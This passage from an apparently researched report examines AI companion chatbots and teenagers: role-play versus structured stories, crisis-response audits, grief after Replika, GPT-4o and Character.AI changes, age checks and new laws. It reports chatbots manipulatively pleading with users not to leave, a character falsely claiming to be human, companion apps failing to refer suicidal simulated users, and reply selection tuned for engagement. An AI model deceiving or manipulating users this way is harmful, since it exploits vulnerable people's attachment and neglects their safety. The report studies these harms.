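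A story makes it clearer whom a character is addressing. When Ingrid says "Don't leave me" in a chat at bedtime, she may be talking to the hero, the user or both. In a story, she can beg the hero to stay while the user closes the app without answering. This might spare some users the guilt described in the Reddit posts. One poster knew the chatbot wasn't real but still felt bad about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot.

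Privacy helps people talk about things they are ashamed of, but it also hides those things from anyone who could help. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which a therapist character promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Character.AI later put users' chats up for sale. People rarely expect a public post to stay secret, so they will probably confide less in one, but strangers can see and mock what they do share.

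A story's ending gives users a place to stop without having to say goodbye to anyone. This avoids the chatbots' pleas to stay that De Freitas and colleagues studied, though a cliffhanger can still keep users going out of curiosity.

### One message in three formats

Suppose a 15-year-old who has had a terrible week is role-playing a story set in an inn, and she writes, "I don't want to be here any more." She might mean that her character wants to leave the inn, or that she herself doesn't want to be at her school or to be alive.

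In open-ended role-play, she gives the line to her character, who says it to Ingrid. The system has her message, the recent conversation and perhaps weeks of notes about her. It can continue the scene by having Ingrid offer the character a bed until the snow stops, which is a good reply unless she is talking about herself. It can instead drop the role, ask her whether she is, and show her how to reach a crisis line.

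In a structured story, she can only pick from the options on the screen, so she can't enter her sentence and no character can answer it badly. But the system also has no sign that anything is wrong, so it can't offer help. If she puts the sentence in the premise instead, the app could show a help message before the story starts, refuse the premise, or generate a sad story about a girl at an inn.

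With a creation tool, she might animate Ingrid saying the line and post the clip. The company could check it before publication. A friend who recognised the mood might call her, and a stranger might leave a cruel comment. If she never posts it, probably nobody will respond.

The structured story is the format least likely to give a user a terrible reply, but also the least likely to give her a good one. How much she loses depends on how well a chat would have handled her message.

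In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations with simulated users in a suicidal crisis, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl. The researchers, from Singapore's media regulator and the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested Replika, three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a therapist and a bullying cheerleader) and four general-purpose models. The rate of referral to crisis help was 5.4% for the companion apps and 82.9% for the general-purpose models.

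The kind characters were no safer than the bully. At least five harmful behaviours appeared in 85% of conversations with the best friend, 87% with the bully and 93% with the therapist. The Character.AI characters were also less likely to fully recognise the danger once the simulated user moved from suicidal thoughts to an explicit plan.

Another language model scored the conversations, and the simulated users wrote in a Singaporean style that may have confused some of the chatbots. Still, the gap in referrals is very large. If real teenagers got similar replies, moving them to a menu would prevent a lot of harm while taking away little help.

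The results also show that a chat format doesn't have to produce harmful replies, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were far safer than the companion apps. Fictional characters aren't necessary for harm either, because xAI's Grok 4.3, also a general-purpose model, was nearly as harmful as the companion apps.

### The case for structured stories

Apart from limiting what users and characters can say to each other, a structured story is easier to check in advance. Suppose a story has six decisions with three options each, and every choice leads to a new scene. Counting the opening, the number of scenes is:

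1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,093

An editor could read all of them in a few days, and there would be fewer if some branches rejoined. Nobody can read every possible chat in advance, because the user might type anything.

This advantage mostly disappears when the user writes the premise, as Stories allows. The model writes the scenes after that, so the company can't approve every scene beforehand and must rely on filters and on tests of the model. It still has less unpredictable input to deal with than in chat (one premise instead of a hundred messages). Full checking is realistic for the finished episodes of Series and for stories the company has written itself.

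Parents might also find a checked story easier to judge. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* reports that parents compared characters to films, reasoning that a child who is too young for a film shouldn't interact with its characters. But the parents and experts in that 2025 study also worried about friendly characters that change without warning. In one example, a young person said they wanted to draw, and the companion was suddenly holding them in its arms. A rating for a finished story covers everything in it, but a rating for a character is of little use if the character can change like this.

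The other hope is that users will care more about making something and less about being with someone. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, which analyses 334 Reddit entries about compulsive use, offers some support. People hooked on role-play reported trying other creative outlets or hobbies in 19 entries, and found them helpful in 18. They wrote stories, drew, played games or role-played with other people.

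Those substitutes mostly didn't involve a chatbot, so the result may not apply to an app that writes the story for the user. Some entries described a decline in the person's own writing ability. The substitutes may also suit some users better than others. All four companionship users who reported trying to build real relationships found it helpful, but none of the three role-players did. These numbers are tiny, but it is plausible that a lonely person would need friends more than a creative outlet such as video editing.

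### The same chat under another name

A company can call its product role-play or entertainment without changing how it works. On Google Play, Character.AI advertises its app for "roleplay, fan fiction, RPG adventures, or storytelling" and as "Interactive Entertainment, Reimagined with AI".

The same listing also advertises "AI chat" with the user's favourite characters. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes that the company has marketed the product as "AI that feels alive". Both descriptions fit the same service, in which the user types freely and in private to a lasting character, with no set ending, so changing the label doesn't change anything in the table above.

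The best-known harms happened during fictional role-play. Sewell Setzer was role-playing, and the fictional setting did not protect him. Characters can also deny being fictional. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips describes asking an Oscar Wilde character on Character.AI in November 2026 whether it was human. It replied, "I am quite human, I assure you". Few people would believe this from Oscar Wilde, but the same answer would be more convincing from a character written as the girl next door.

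Sewell's case is a strong objection to relying on a fictional label, but a much weaker objection to structured stories, because his role-play was open-ended chat. Stories removes most of the free text and gives the plot an end, so it is a real change of format for teenagers.

Some of Character.AI's other products change less. Series adds episodes, but adults can still have the usual kind of chatbot conversation afterwards. Books falls in between, and how much it changes depends on the mode.

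### When distress looks like plot

Fiction can help people talk about things they can't say directly. In the posts analysed for *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, one user found it easier to describe panic through a role-play scene than to explain it to someone. Another used invented scenarios to approach painful experiences from a distance. Child therapists use puppets and stories for much the same reason.

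The same distance makes distress harder to detect. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chats, used a model to label messages. The model was instructed to use the context to work out whether the user was role-playing, which a filter that checks one line at a time can't do.

Even a fairly good filter would raise many false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 dark role-play messages, 100 express the user's own distress and the rest are fictional. A filter that catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the fictional ones would raise 90 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would be correct.

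In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among 102 adults who used a role-play platform built to resemble Character.AI. An automatic moderation tool, whose results the researchers checked, flagged 24% of exchanges from the mentally healthiest group but only 9% from the group with the most depression, loneliness and anxiety. Most flags were for violence or harassment, presumably because the healthier users played more adventures and quarrels. Flags for self-harm were rare in both groups.

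A company can tolerate false alarms if its response is mild. Asking "Is this about the story or about you?" delays a novelist by a few seconds and might matter a great deal to someone in trouble. Locking the account or alerting a parent after every alarm would be much harder to justify.

Structured stories largely avoid the problem of interpreting messages because users send few of them, but they don't reveal which users are distressed. A teenager who always picks the bleakest option may be miserable or may just like tragedies.

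### Stories can be compulsive too

Escapist role-play was the most common type of compulsive use in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, with 125 entries, compared with 86 about companionship. Role-players described running several versions of a story at once, or being unable to resist the next plot idea. In 22 entries, they already had a problem with maladaptive daydreaming (fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life).

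Among the entries that described symptoms, 66% of those about role-play reported preoccupation, compared with 47% of those about companionship. Difficulty managing emotions was less common in role-play, at 17% compared with 36%. Moving someone from companionship to role-play might therefore leave them less upset but just as absorbed. The entries come from people who had posted about a problem, so they can't show how often either kind of use becomes compulsive.

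Some teenagers also described effects that lasted after the role-play ended. One sometimes couldn't tell whether a remembered event had happened in a chat or in ordinary life. Another was starting to resemble their characters more than they liked. Not all of this is alarming, since many teenagers try out personalities and actors sometimes stay partly in a role after they stop performing. But it suggests that a made-up world can affect someone strongly even without a romance.

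All of these people were using free-form chatbots, and part of the appeal was that they could make anything happen with very little effort. A story that offers three options at a time has much less of that appeal. But someone who wanted to see every ending of the six-decision story above would have to reach 729 of them.

### Old characters and old incentives

Stories lets teenagers keep their favourite characters. A teenager who had talked to Ingrid every night could meet her again in the snowstorm and still feel that she was the same person. Seeing Ingrid without being able to talk to her might even make the teenager more eager to find her elsewhere, for instance by giving a false age.

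The attachment could also fade. The Ingrid in the story doesn't ask about the exam and can't reply to a confession, so the teenager may come to see her more like a character in a favourite series. A cautious company could start with an entirely new cast, though it would lose one of its best ways of persuading teenagers to try the format.

The business incentive also remains in a story format. Chai's method of picking the reply most likely to keep someone talking would work on stories almost unchanged. The system could generate four endings to a scene and show the one most likely to make users tap "continue", and it would probably learn to produce a lot of cliffhangers.

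A story format gives a company fewer ways to act on the incentive to keep users engaged, because the user doesn't have to answer a character who begs them to stay. A badly designed menu could bring the pressure back, for example by showing a crying character and a choice between "Comfort her" and "Walk away". The company would need to test for this, just as it would for manipulative goodbyes in chat.

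How a company charges may matter more than the format. Series charges for the last two episodes of a show, so its income from the episodes depends on how many people want to see the ending, not on how many hours they spend. The writers still have a reason to end episode eight on a cliffhanger, but no reason to make the show endless. If the company earns more from the chats that follow, it again has an incentive to maximize the time people spend.

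### What studies of role-play users show

Research suggests that some role-play users also see their chatbot as a companion. In the first survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues, 53% of those who used it mainly for entertainment described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "emotional support".

In their follow-up about a year later, Zhang and colleagues also compared how the 331 people still using chatbots described the relationship at each point. The number who mentioned companionship rose from 173 to 217. The comparison excludes people who had stopped, so it can't show that most role-players end up with a companion.

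*Digital Companionship* (2025) found similar movement in interviews with users of Replika and ChatGPT. Most Replika users mainly wanted company and ChatGPT users mainly wanted to get things done, but both groups moved between practical and emotional uses. A company therefore can't assume that someone who comes for a story will only want a story. To keep storytelling separate from companionship, it has to restrict what the product lets people do.

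Deng and colleagues provide some evidence on whether the character's role matters. Participants chatted with a character for about ten minutes a day for a week and reported their mood with emojis. Mentors and supportive friends improved mood in every group. The effects of romantic partners and antagonists ranged from a slight decline to a large improvement. In separate interviews, one person said a harsh character stayed "in my head" and made them blunter with other people.

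The researchers also followed participants for a week after they stopped. Depression scores in a group of ten mildly distressed people fell during use and then rose again, which the researchers interpret as a rebound. But their reported test result for the rise (Z = 1.05) would normally give a p-value of about 0.29, not the 0.04 in the paper, so the rise could easily be due to chance. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot. It offers little reason to think role-play is either a treatment or a danger for most adults over a week.

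None of these studies compares open-ended role-play with structured stories. There appears to be no published study of how Stories affects its users, and no independent test of how it responds to a premise that suggests the user is distressed. Testers could easily run such a test by using accounts registered to 15-year-olds, entering the same few premises several hundred times, and counting how often the app offered help, ignored the distress or turned it into a plot.

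## What happens to users when companion chat is taken away?

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. Replika's maker, Luka, strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users worldwide without warning. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject". The Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* describes the new replies as corporate-sounding scripts, which users experienced as a change in personality and a loss.

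### The Replika study

The most detailed study of the reaction is *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* by De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), which shares its lead author with the research on manipulative goodbyes. The researchers collected 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 on Reddit forums about Replika and used language models to label each post's mood.

After the update, posts rose from about 93 a day to 374. Negative posts went from 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60, though many of the "joyful" posts turned out to be ironic or about ways around the filter. Moods on a forum can also shift with the season, so the researchers made the same before-and-after comparison for 2022. The negative share of posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 and fell by 1 point in 2022, which gives the update an estimated effect of 12 points:

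0.11 − (−0.01) = 0.12

A comparison with a later Replika update gave 15 points.

Much of the reaction was grief. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad, and found that 60 linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika and 40 to losing it. Forum moderators put up links to suicide prevention hotlines. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63 (from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts), while posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

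The study counts posts, and upset people post more, so it can't show how many of Replika's users were grieving.

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the grief to "identity discontinuity", the feeling that the companion is no longer the same individual. If Ingrid the innkeeper began answering every kind word with a stock phrase, she could seem like somebody else even if she kept her name and all her memories.

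In one experiment, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update to their companion. Those who imagined that it had turned cold rated their expected mourning at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. The option to go back to the old version lowered the rating from 51 to 39. In another experiment, with 302 users, some improvements also raised expected mourning. Better language skills raised it only from 14 to 21, but the ability to be "deeply in love" with over 600 other users raised it to 40.

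These were imaginary updates, and people may predict their own grief badly. Still, the results fit what happened at Replika, where users mourned the companion even though it stayed available. Seven weeks after the removal, Luka let people who had signed up before February 2023 restore their old companions.

### GPT-4o, Soulmate and Moxie

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, then brought GPT-4o back for paying users after they protested. According to notices listed in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement on January 29, 2026, and retired it about two weeks later.

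Some users believed that their companion existed only in GPT-4o. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," wrote one user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). Others thought they could move their companion to another platform. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn quote one such user in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026): "we started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid". Many complaints were more ordinary. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning, but also an English-speaking user who thought the new model was worse at reasoning.

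Smaller products have disappeared completely. The companion app Soulmate closed in 2023 with about a week's notice, and some users held digital funerals. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 58 Soulmate users, who often spoke of a death and tried to recreate the companion on another platform. Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten, shut down after its maker failed to raise money. The company released software meant to keep the robot's basic functions working, but families still had to deal with upset children.

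Do and colleagues also looked for a common pattern across such events. They listed 30 changes that disrupted relationships with AI companions, and had enough data to model 19 of them, using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. For each event, they compared the 90 days before with the 14 days after, and used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to adjust for wider trends.

In an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 1.1% would do so afterwards. This change is small across a forum but could be serious for the people who wrote the extra posts. Stress then declined slowly over the two weeks.

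How strongly users reacted depended on what the company removed and how. Changes that took away something the relationship relied on raised the odds of suicidal expression by 46% more than milder changes. Where a company offered no practical help, such as a way to export old chats or keep using an old model, the odds of loneliness rose by 49% more. Both estimates are very uncertain, with ranges of roughly 10% to 91% and 7% to 108%. The list of events also leans towards those that caused an outcry, because Do and colleagues generally included an event only if there was evidence of a negative reaction or users had lost access entirely.

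The study found no sign that the reaction was stronger when a change affected a vulnerable group such as minors. This is weak evidence that minors cope as well as adults, because there were few such changes and few young children use the forum.

### How teenagers reacted to Character.AI's ban

The teenagers quoted in news reports in November 2025 were mostly upset. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes a 13-year-old girl who said, "I'm losing the memories I had with these bots." Her old chats were still on the site, but she could no longer add to them. Another teenager used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, quotes a teenager who "cried over it for days".

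Some young people objected to the breadth of the ban more than to the idea of limits. In the posts analysed for *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, one person wrote that the app had helped their mental health but that, as a minor, they could no longer use it. Another argued that many teenagers used such apps for comfort and creativity, not mainly for sexual content. A third wanted platforms to block sexual material and set sensible limits for younger users.

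Relief is easiest to find among adults. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families, said he had never seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, 2025). Some teenagers were probably relieved too, since some had already tried to quit. How many is unknown, because teenagers who find it easier to stay away have little reason to write about it on a Character.AI forum.

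### Why the company phased in the ban

Character.AI cut chat time gradually over about four weeks. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a spokesperson said the company had announced the change widely to give users time to adjust. It had also consulted experts in teenagers' online safety and gave young users lists of other forums and mental health resources.

Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that Character.AI gave some "power users" several more weeks of hour-long chats with characters they already knew. This seems sensible because these users would presumably find stopping hardest, although it kept those with the greatest exposure on the platform longest.

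Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the ban but warned that children might feel as if a best friend had died. She told KQED that suicidal behaviour had sometimes followed an abrupt loss. She asked California's health department to alert parents, but the department didn't respond to KQED's questions about it. Sewell Setzer's mother interpreted his despondency after losing his phone as a mixture of withdrawal and grief.

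Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media thought the time limits were better than an overnight cutoff, but he wanted a slower reduction, guidance for parents and direct help connecting distressed children with clinicians. A 14-year-old who has just lost their main confidant would find it hard to get help using only a list of resources.

Some evidence supports giving users notice. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning that an AI interaction was about to end reduced feelings of loss, particularly among people who were more attached. The experiment covered a single immersive interaction, so it can't show whether four weeks' notice was long enough.

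Whether people believe the loss is final may also matter. Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied about 800 Reddit posts and concluded that users who thought they could get a companion back often got stuck trying repeatedly to fix it. One kept feeding old conversations into new chatbots and described being unable to stop "this cyclical sequence of pain". In the Replika research, people expected to mourn less if the companion could be restored, but there the company restored it. Character.AI's ban falls between these cases, because a 17-year-old knows that the characters will be available again when they turn 18.

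### Where did the teenagers go?

No one appears to have published a count of how many users moved to other companion apps or general assistants, used false adult accounts, or gave up chatbots.

The available traffic data come from before the ban. Jones reports Similarweb's estimates that from August to October 2025, American visitors to Character.AI's website came 26 times a month and stayed about 18 minutes each time. That is nearly eight hours a month, six times as long as visitors spent on ChatGPT's site. Similarweb doesn't report under-18s separately, so the same figures for December couldn't show where those users went.

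Later figures are also weak evidence of what happened to users. Character.AI's fall in monthly users is undated, and Chai's growth that winter may be due entirely to its larger models. Coinlive's *Character.AI Faces User Backlash After Viral Deletion Prompt Sparks Mass Departures* describes people deleting their accounts but doesn't establish how many were minors. It also quotes the chief executive's expectation that "some users will churn".

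App-store data could provide better evidence, because the ban reached the United States before other countries. If many teenagers moved to PolyBuzz or Talkie, those apps' American downloads should have jumped in late November, with similar jumps elsewhere as the ban arrived. If the timing matched across several countries, that would be fairly strong evidence. Download figures still wouldn't count teenagers who already had a second app, or anyone who used ChatGPT instead.

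Some teenagers stayed by passing as adults. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, calls the company's enforcement of age limits weak and cites anecdotal evidence that young people still get in. The ban may have made lying about age more tempting. Until November 2025, teenagers who gave their real age could use a version of chat with extra protections. After that, they could chat only by passing as adults, which gave them access to the adult version.

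Where users go next matters because safeguards differ widely between platforms. General-purpose models were on average far more likely than Replika and Character.AI to refer simulated users in crisis to help, so a teenager who took their troubles to ChatGPT might be safer than before, though not necessarily less attached. One who moved to PolyBuzz, where chatbots often responded manipulatively when users said goodbye, could be worse off. The ban's overall effect on safety can't be calculated without knowing how many teenagers moved to each kind of platform.

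### How age assurance works

Age assurance means estimating or verifying whether a user is a child or an adult. The simplest method is to ask users their age. By March 2025, more than 2.1 million American accounts on Character.AI had declared an age under 18, according to Képernyőidő's *Csődbe ment a Character.AI* (2026), a Hungarian article on the bankruptcy. Asking identifies only the children who answer truthfully, so enforcing the ban required other methods.

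**Behavioural estimates** infer a user's age from what they do on the service. Character.AI's model uses their choice of characters and other data from the site or from third parties. techyes reports in *Character ai under 18 chat ban* that the company applied the model to both new and existing users. Most users don't have to do anything, but the company has to analyse some fairly private behaviour. Bloomberg Government reports that Megan Garcia called the age checks "meaningless without transparency" about how they would work. Character.AI doesn't appear to have published an error rate.

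**Face estimates** use a selfie. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) cites tests by the US standards agency NIST in which even the best systems of 2024 were off by 3 to 5 years on average for teenagers. With errors that large, a system can easily classify a 15-year-old as an adult. The model in *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) also tended to overestimate the ages of younger people, which makes this mistake more likely. A service can compensate by requiring an estimated age of, say, 23, but then many 20-year-olds will fail and need another check.

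Age estimates from voice may be worse. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested three general-purpose AI models that accept audio on recordings of children under 13. The models classified the children as over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses. Every model that answered judged some children aged 5 to 11 to be over 18. Specialised age-checking products might do better.

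Identity documents give a date of birth, so the service doesn't have to guess a user's age. Adults whom Character.AI's model mistakes for minors can show government ID to Persona, an outside verification company. A teenager may be able to use a parent's ID unless the service also matches it to a face, and some adults have no suitable document. The check also links a real name to an app where people may have discussed their sex lives or suicidal thoughts, even if a separate company handles the document.

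Estimating users' ages reduces their privacy, as checking documents does. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* warns that mandatory age checks would encourage companies to analyse biometric data, such as faces and voices. Sensitive data also may not stay with the company that collected it, as KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) notes of Character.AI's chats. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) groups age verification with ineffective ideas copied from social media regulation. Although the loss of privacy is real, calling age verification ineffective seems too strong for a platform that previously relied on self-reported birthdates.

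### A small error rate on a large platform

Suppose a platform has 20 million users, of whom 2 million are minors. An age model that is right 95% of the time for both groups would miss 100,000 minors and wrongly flag 900,000 adults. The company could make the model stricter, with invented results like these:

| Setting | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Share of flagged users who are adults |
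|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of minors missed, 5% of adults flagged | 100,000 | 900,000 | 32% |
| 1% of minors missed, 15% of adults flagged | 20,000 | 2,700,000 | 58% |

The stricter setting would stop 80,000 more minors but would require 1.8 million more adults to prove their age or lose their chats. A struggling company therefore has a strong reason to choose the looser setting.

Age-check errors also won't be spread evenly among users. A 16-year-old who badly wants to keep talking to Ingrid can give a false birthdate, switch to characters that adults prefer and ask an older brother to take the selfie. The minors who get past the checks will probably include some of the most attached, whom the ban was supposed to protect most.

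### Does distress show value or dependence?

Teenagers who cried for days over the ban may have lost something good. People also grieve when a friend moves away or a favourite series ends, and their grief doesn't mean the friendship or the series was bad for them. On this reading, the ban removed a source of comfort from people who had few others.

The other reading is that days of misery after losing an app are a sign of dependence, which continued access would have made worse. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a comparison of GPT models, cites a researcher who made a similar argument about GPT-4o, that if a model attuned to people's emotions can lead them to campaign against its retirement, their attachment is itself a safety concern.

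Both readings predict that users will be distressed in the first week, so the forum posts can't show which is right. Anger is even weaker evidence. 404 Media's *'Lobotomized'* describes a near-universal revolt among Character.AI users over advertisements, usage limits and changes to the models. Replika users had also called their companions "lobotomized", but some of them were describing the loss of a partner.

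Data on how users are doing months later would be more informative. If the distress came mainly from dependence, former users should recover, sleep better, see more of their friends and perhaps be glad that the chats ended. If the characters were meeting a real need, users with the least support elsewhere should stay lonelier, or improve only once they found a replacement. The experiment in which giving up AI reduced loneliness favours the first prediction, but it didn't study companion chatbots. Do and colleagues followed the forums for only 14 days, and a decline in stress over that period is consistent with both explanations.

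Character.AI's age limit also made a useful comparison possible. Users who turned 18 in the week before the ban kept their characters, while those born two weeks later lost them, at least for a while. The two groups should otherwise be very similar. Researchers could have asked both about sleep, mood, friendships and use of other chatbots in the days before the younger group turned 18. The study would have cost the company little to support, but it would have covered only a short separation, and a 13-year-old facing five years without the characters might react quite differently.

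## What else could reduce the harm, and what does the law require?

A company can keep open-ended chat and still change how its characters behave, how long people can talk to them, and what the app does when someone is in danger. Most of these measures are cheap to build, and lawmakers have made several of them mandatory since 2025. There is much less evidence about whether they help users.

A design framework proposed for teenage users in 2026 has three aims. Attachment-awareness means noticing when a user is becoming dependent, respectful empathy means being kind without pretending to need the user, and ease of exit means letting users leave without making it difficult. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* sets similar priorities and adds user-controlled memory, chat histories that users can take to another service, and emotional as well as technical support for quitting.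 Its researchers drew these ideas from teenagers' posts and did not test a redesigned companion.

### Goodbyes

A neutral farewell is probably the easiest fix. The company can instruct the model to accept a goodbye and have a small second model check the reply before the app shows it. Flourish produced no manipulative farewells in the farewell audit, which shows that an app can do this reliably.

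The direct time saving looks small, since even the most effective manipulative goodbye kept people chatting for less than a minute and a half longer in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. It might be larger for someone who gets drawn into another hour at 1 a.m., but the experiments stopped after ten minutes and did not measure sleep or well-being.

A company that trains on whether users keep talking would also need to change its training data. Otherwise, Ingrid the innkeeper's plain "Goodnight" would still score 0 because it is the last reply, and the reward model would work against the farewell filter. Leaving out every reply that follows a goodbye would remove that penalty.

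### Reminders and time limits

Some laws require a regular notice that the user is talking to an AI. Alex Bores, a New York assembly member, told WSKG (2025) that the notice breaks up the process of developing feelings for a machine. The notice could help a child who believes a character's claim to be human. It seems less useful for the many attached users who already know they are talking to an AI. In the teenagers' posts, that knowledge did not prevent guilt, grief or a sense of obligation.

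The interval between reminders also matters. California and New York chose three hours, and China chose two. Character.AI's average active user spent about two hours a day on the platform, so most users would never see a three-hour reminder. The teenager who reported 89 hours in one week would see about four reminders a day, assuming no breaks, and could presumably dismiss each one with a tap.

Time limits are harder to ignore. Problems also seem to be concentrated in a few users, since a handful accounted for most of the overreliance that Nguyen and colleagues found. If those users also chat the most, a daily cap could reach them while affecting few others. But no trial described so far compared different limits, so there is little basis for choosing two hours over one or three. A cap on one app also doesn't limit use of other apps, and it needs an exception for users in crisis.

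### Crisis detection

Crisis detection uses a model to check each message for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If it finds them, the app can drop the role-play, ask the user directly about them, and show how to reach a crisis line. In tests by Liao and colleagues, general-purpose models referred simulated users to crisis help far more often than companion apps did, so the companion apps' low rate is not due to a limit of the technology. Because the users were simulated, the tests couldn't measure how many real people would call a crisis line.

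Alerting a parent goes further than showing a helpline number, because a parent can help in person. But it could stop a teenager from confiding in anything, and some teenagers are in distress because of their parents. False alarms also matter more when they go to parents. With the hypothetical filter from the discussion of dark role-play, eleven out of twelve alerts would go to the parents of a child who was writing fiction.

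### Memory and neediness

The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues provides the best evidence for toning a companion down, since the colder versions left users less attached and in no worse emotional health. The trial varied warmth in general, so it can't isolate the effect of lines like "the inn gets so lonely at night", but it suggests that removing them would do users little harm. It would have a downside for the company, because people found the colder versions less engaging.

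Limits on memory have had less testing. An app could let a character like Ingrid remember that the hero lost a horse but forget that the user has an exam on Thursday, or it could show users everything it has saved and let them delete it. But forgetting can also be risky. If a user mentions suicide on Monday and writes something ambiguous on Tuesday, the system needs Monday's message to interpret Tuesday's.

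### Parental controls

Character.AI gives parents reports on their child's activity and time on the app, according to eSafety. Sewell Setzer's therapist didn't know about Character.AI, so even a weekly email naming the app might have changed what they talked about. But these tools only work if the child uses an account the parent knows about, and they may work best in families that already talk to each other. None of the trials above tested them.

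### Training for well-being

Chai's method uses a reward model that predicts whether the user will send another message. The model could instead predict the user's answer the next morning to "Are you glad you talked last night?" Ingrid's offer to keep some soup warm might then score higher than the cliffhanger that keeps the user up until 2 a.m.

The data would arrive slowly. If an app has a million sessions a day, asks users about 1% of them, and gets an answer a fifth of the time, it collects 2,000 answers a day. If each answer labels 30 replies, that makes 60,000 labelled replies a day, and the company needs 400 days to match the 24 million that Chai used. A smaller set could still be useful, but it would leave out people who have quit, and users whom the chatbot has flattered may be glad for bad reasons. Chai and Meta have published no results from a companion trained this way.

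A company could start by measuring well-being without training on it. It could run every A/B test for a month instead of a week, ask users about sleep and loneliness, and decline to release a model that does worse. A test that long would at least have detected the fading appeal of the warm model in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

### The main laws compared

| Law | In force | Who it protects | Reminders | Penalties |
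|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Everyone, with extra duties for known minors | Every three hours, for known minors | Lawsuits by injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York, Article 47 | November 5, 2025 | Everyone | At the start and every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day |
| New York, S. 9051-B | January 1, 2027 | Minors | None, but it bars twelve features | Up to $25,000 per violation |
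| China, Interim Measures | July 15, 2026 | Everyone, with extra duties for minors and older people | Every two hours | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), or suspension |

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a companion service to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and to publish its details. The protocol must include referring users to crisis services. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must disclose that the chatbot isn't human. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to an AI, remind them to take breaks, and take reasonable steps against sexually explicit images and suggestions. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

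The phrase "knows is a minor" weakens these duties. A company that never checks ages knows of fewer minors, so it owes the extra protections to fewer people.

Amendments weakened the bill. They replaced outside audits with self-reporting and exempted video games, and some supporters then withdrew, according to a California Legislature analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a related bill, AB 1064. According to the California State Assembly, it would have kept minors away from any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual interactions with a child.

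Newsom signed SB 1119, the new bill he had promised, on September 10, 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that it sets time limits for minors and requires companies to have safety plans and to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the bill. Levy (2026) explains in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the law also brings back the independent audit. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the law amends the section of SB 243 that contains the reminder and crisis duties, but not the section that defines a companion chatbot.

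### New York

New York's first companion law, Article 47, imposes two main duties on companies. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires them to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. *Section 1702* (2025) requires them to regularly notify users of all ages that they are not talking to a human. The state attorney general enforces both duties, and *Section 1703* sets the daily penalties.

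The second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, regulates the character's behaviour. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve features that companies may not offer to minors. They include flattery, emotional appeals, unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and encouragement to keep the conversations secret. A chatbot also may not use personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before. The list closely matches the design features that researchers associate with attachment.

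One clause bars outputs that put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails. It doesn't stop a company from training for engagement in general, so Chai's method would remain legal as long as the guardrails still worked.

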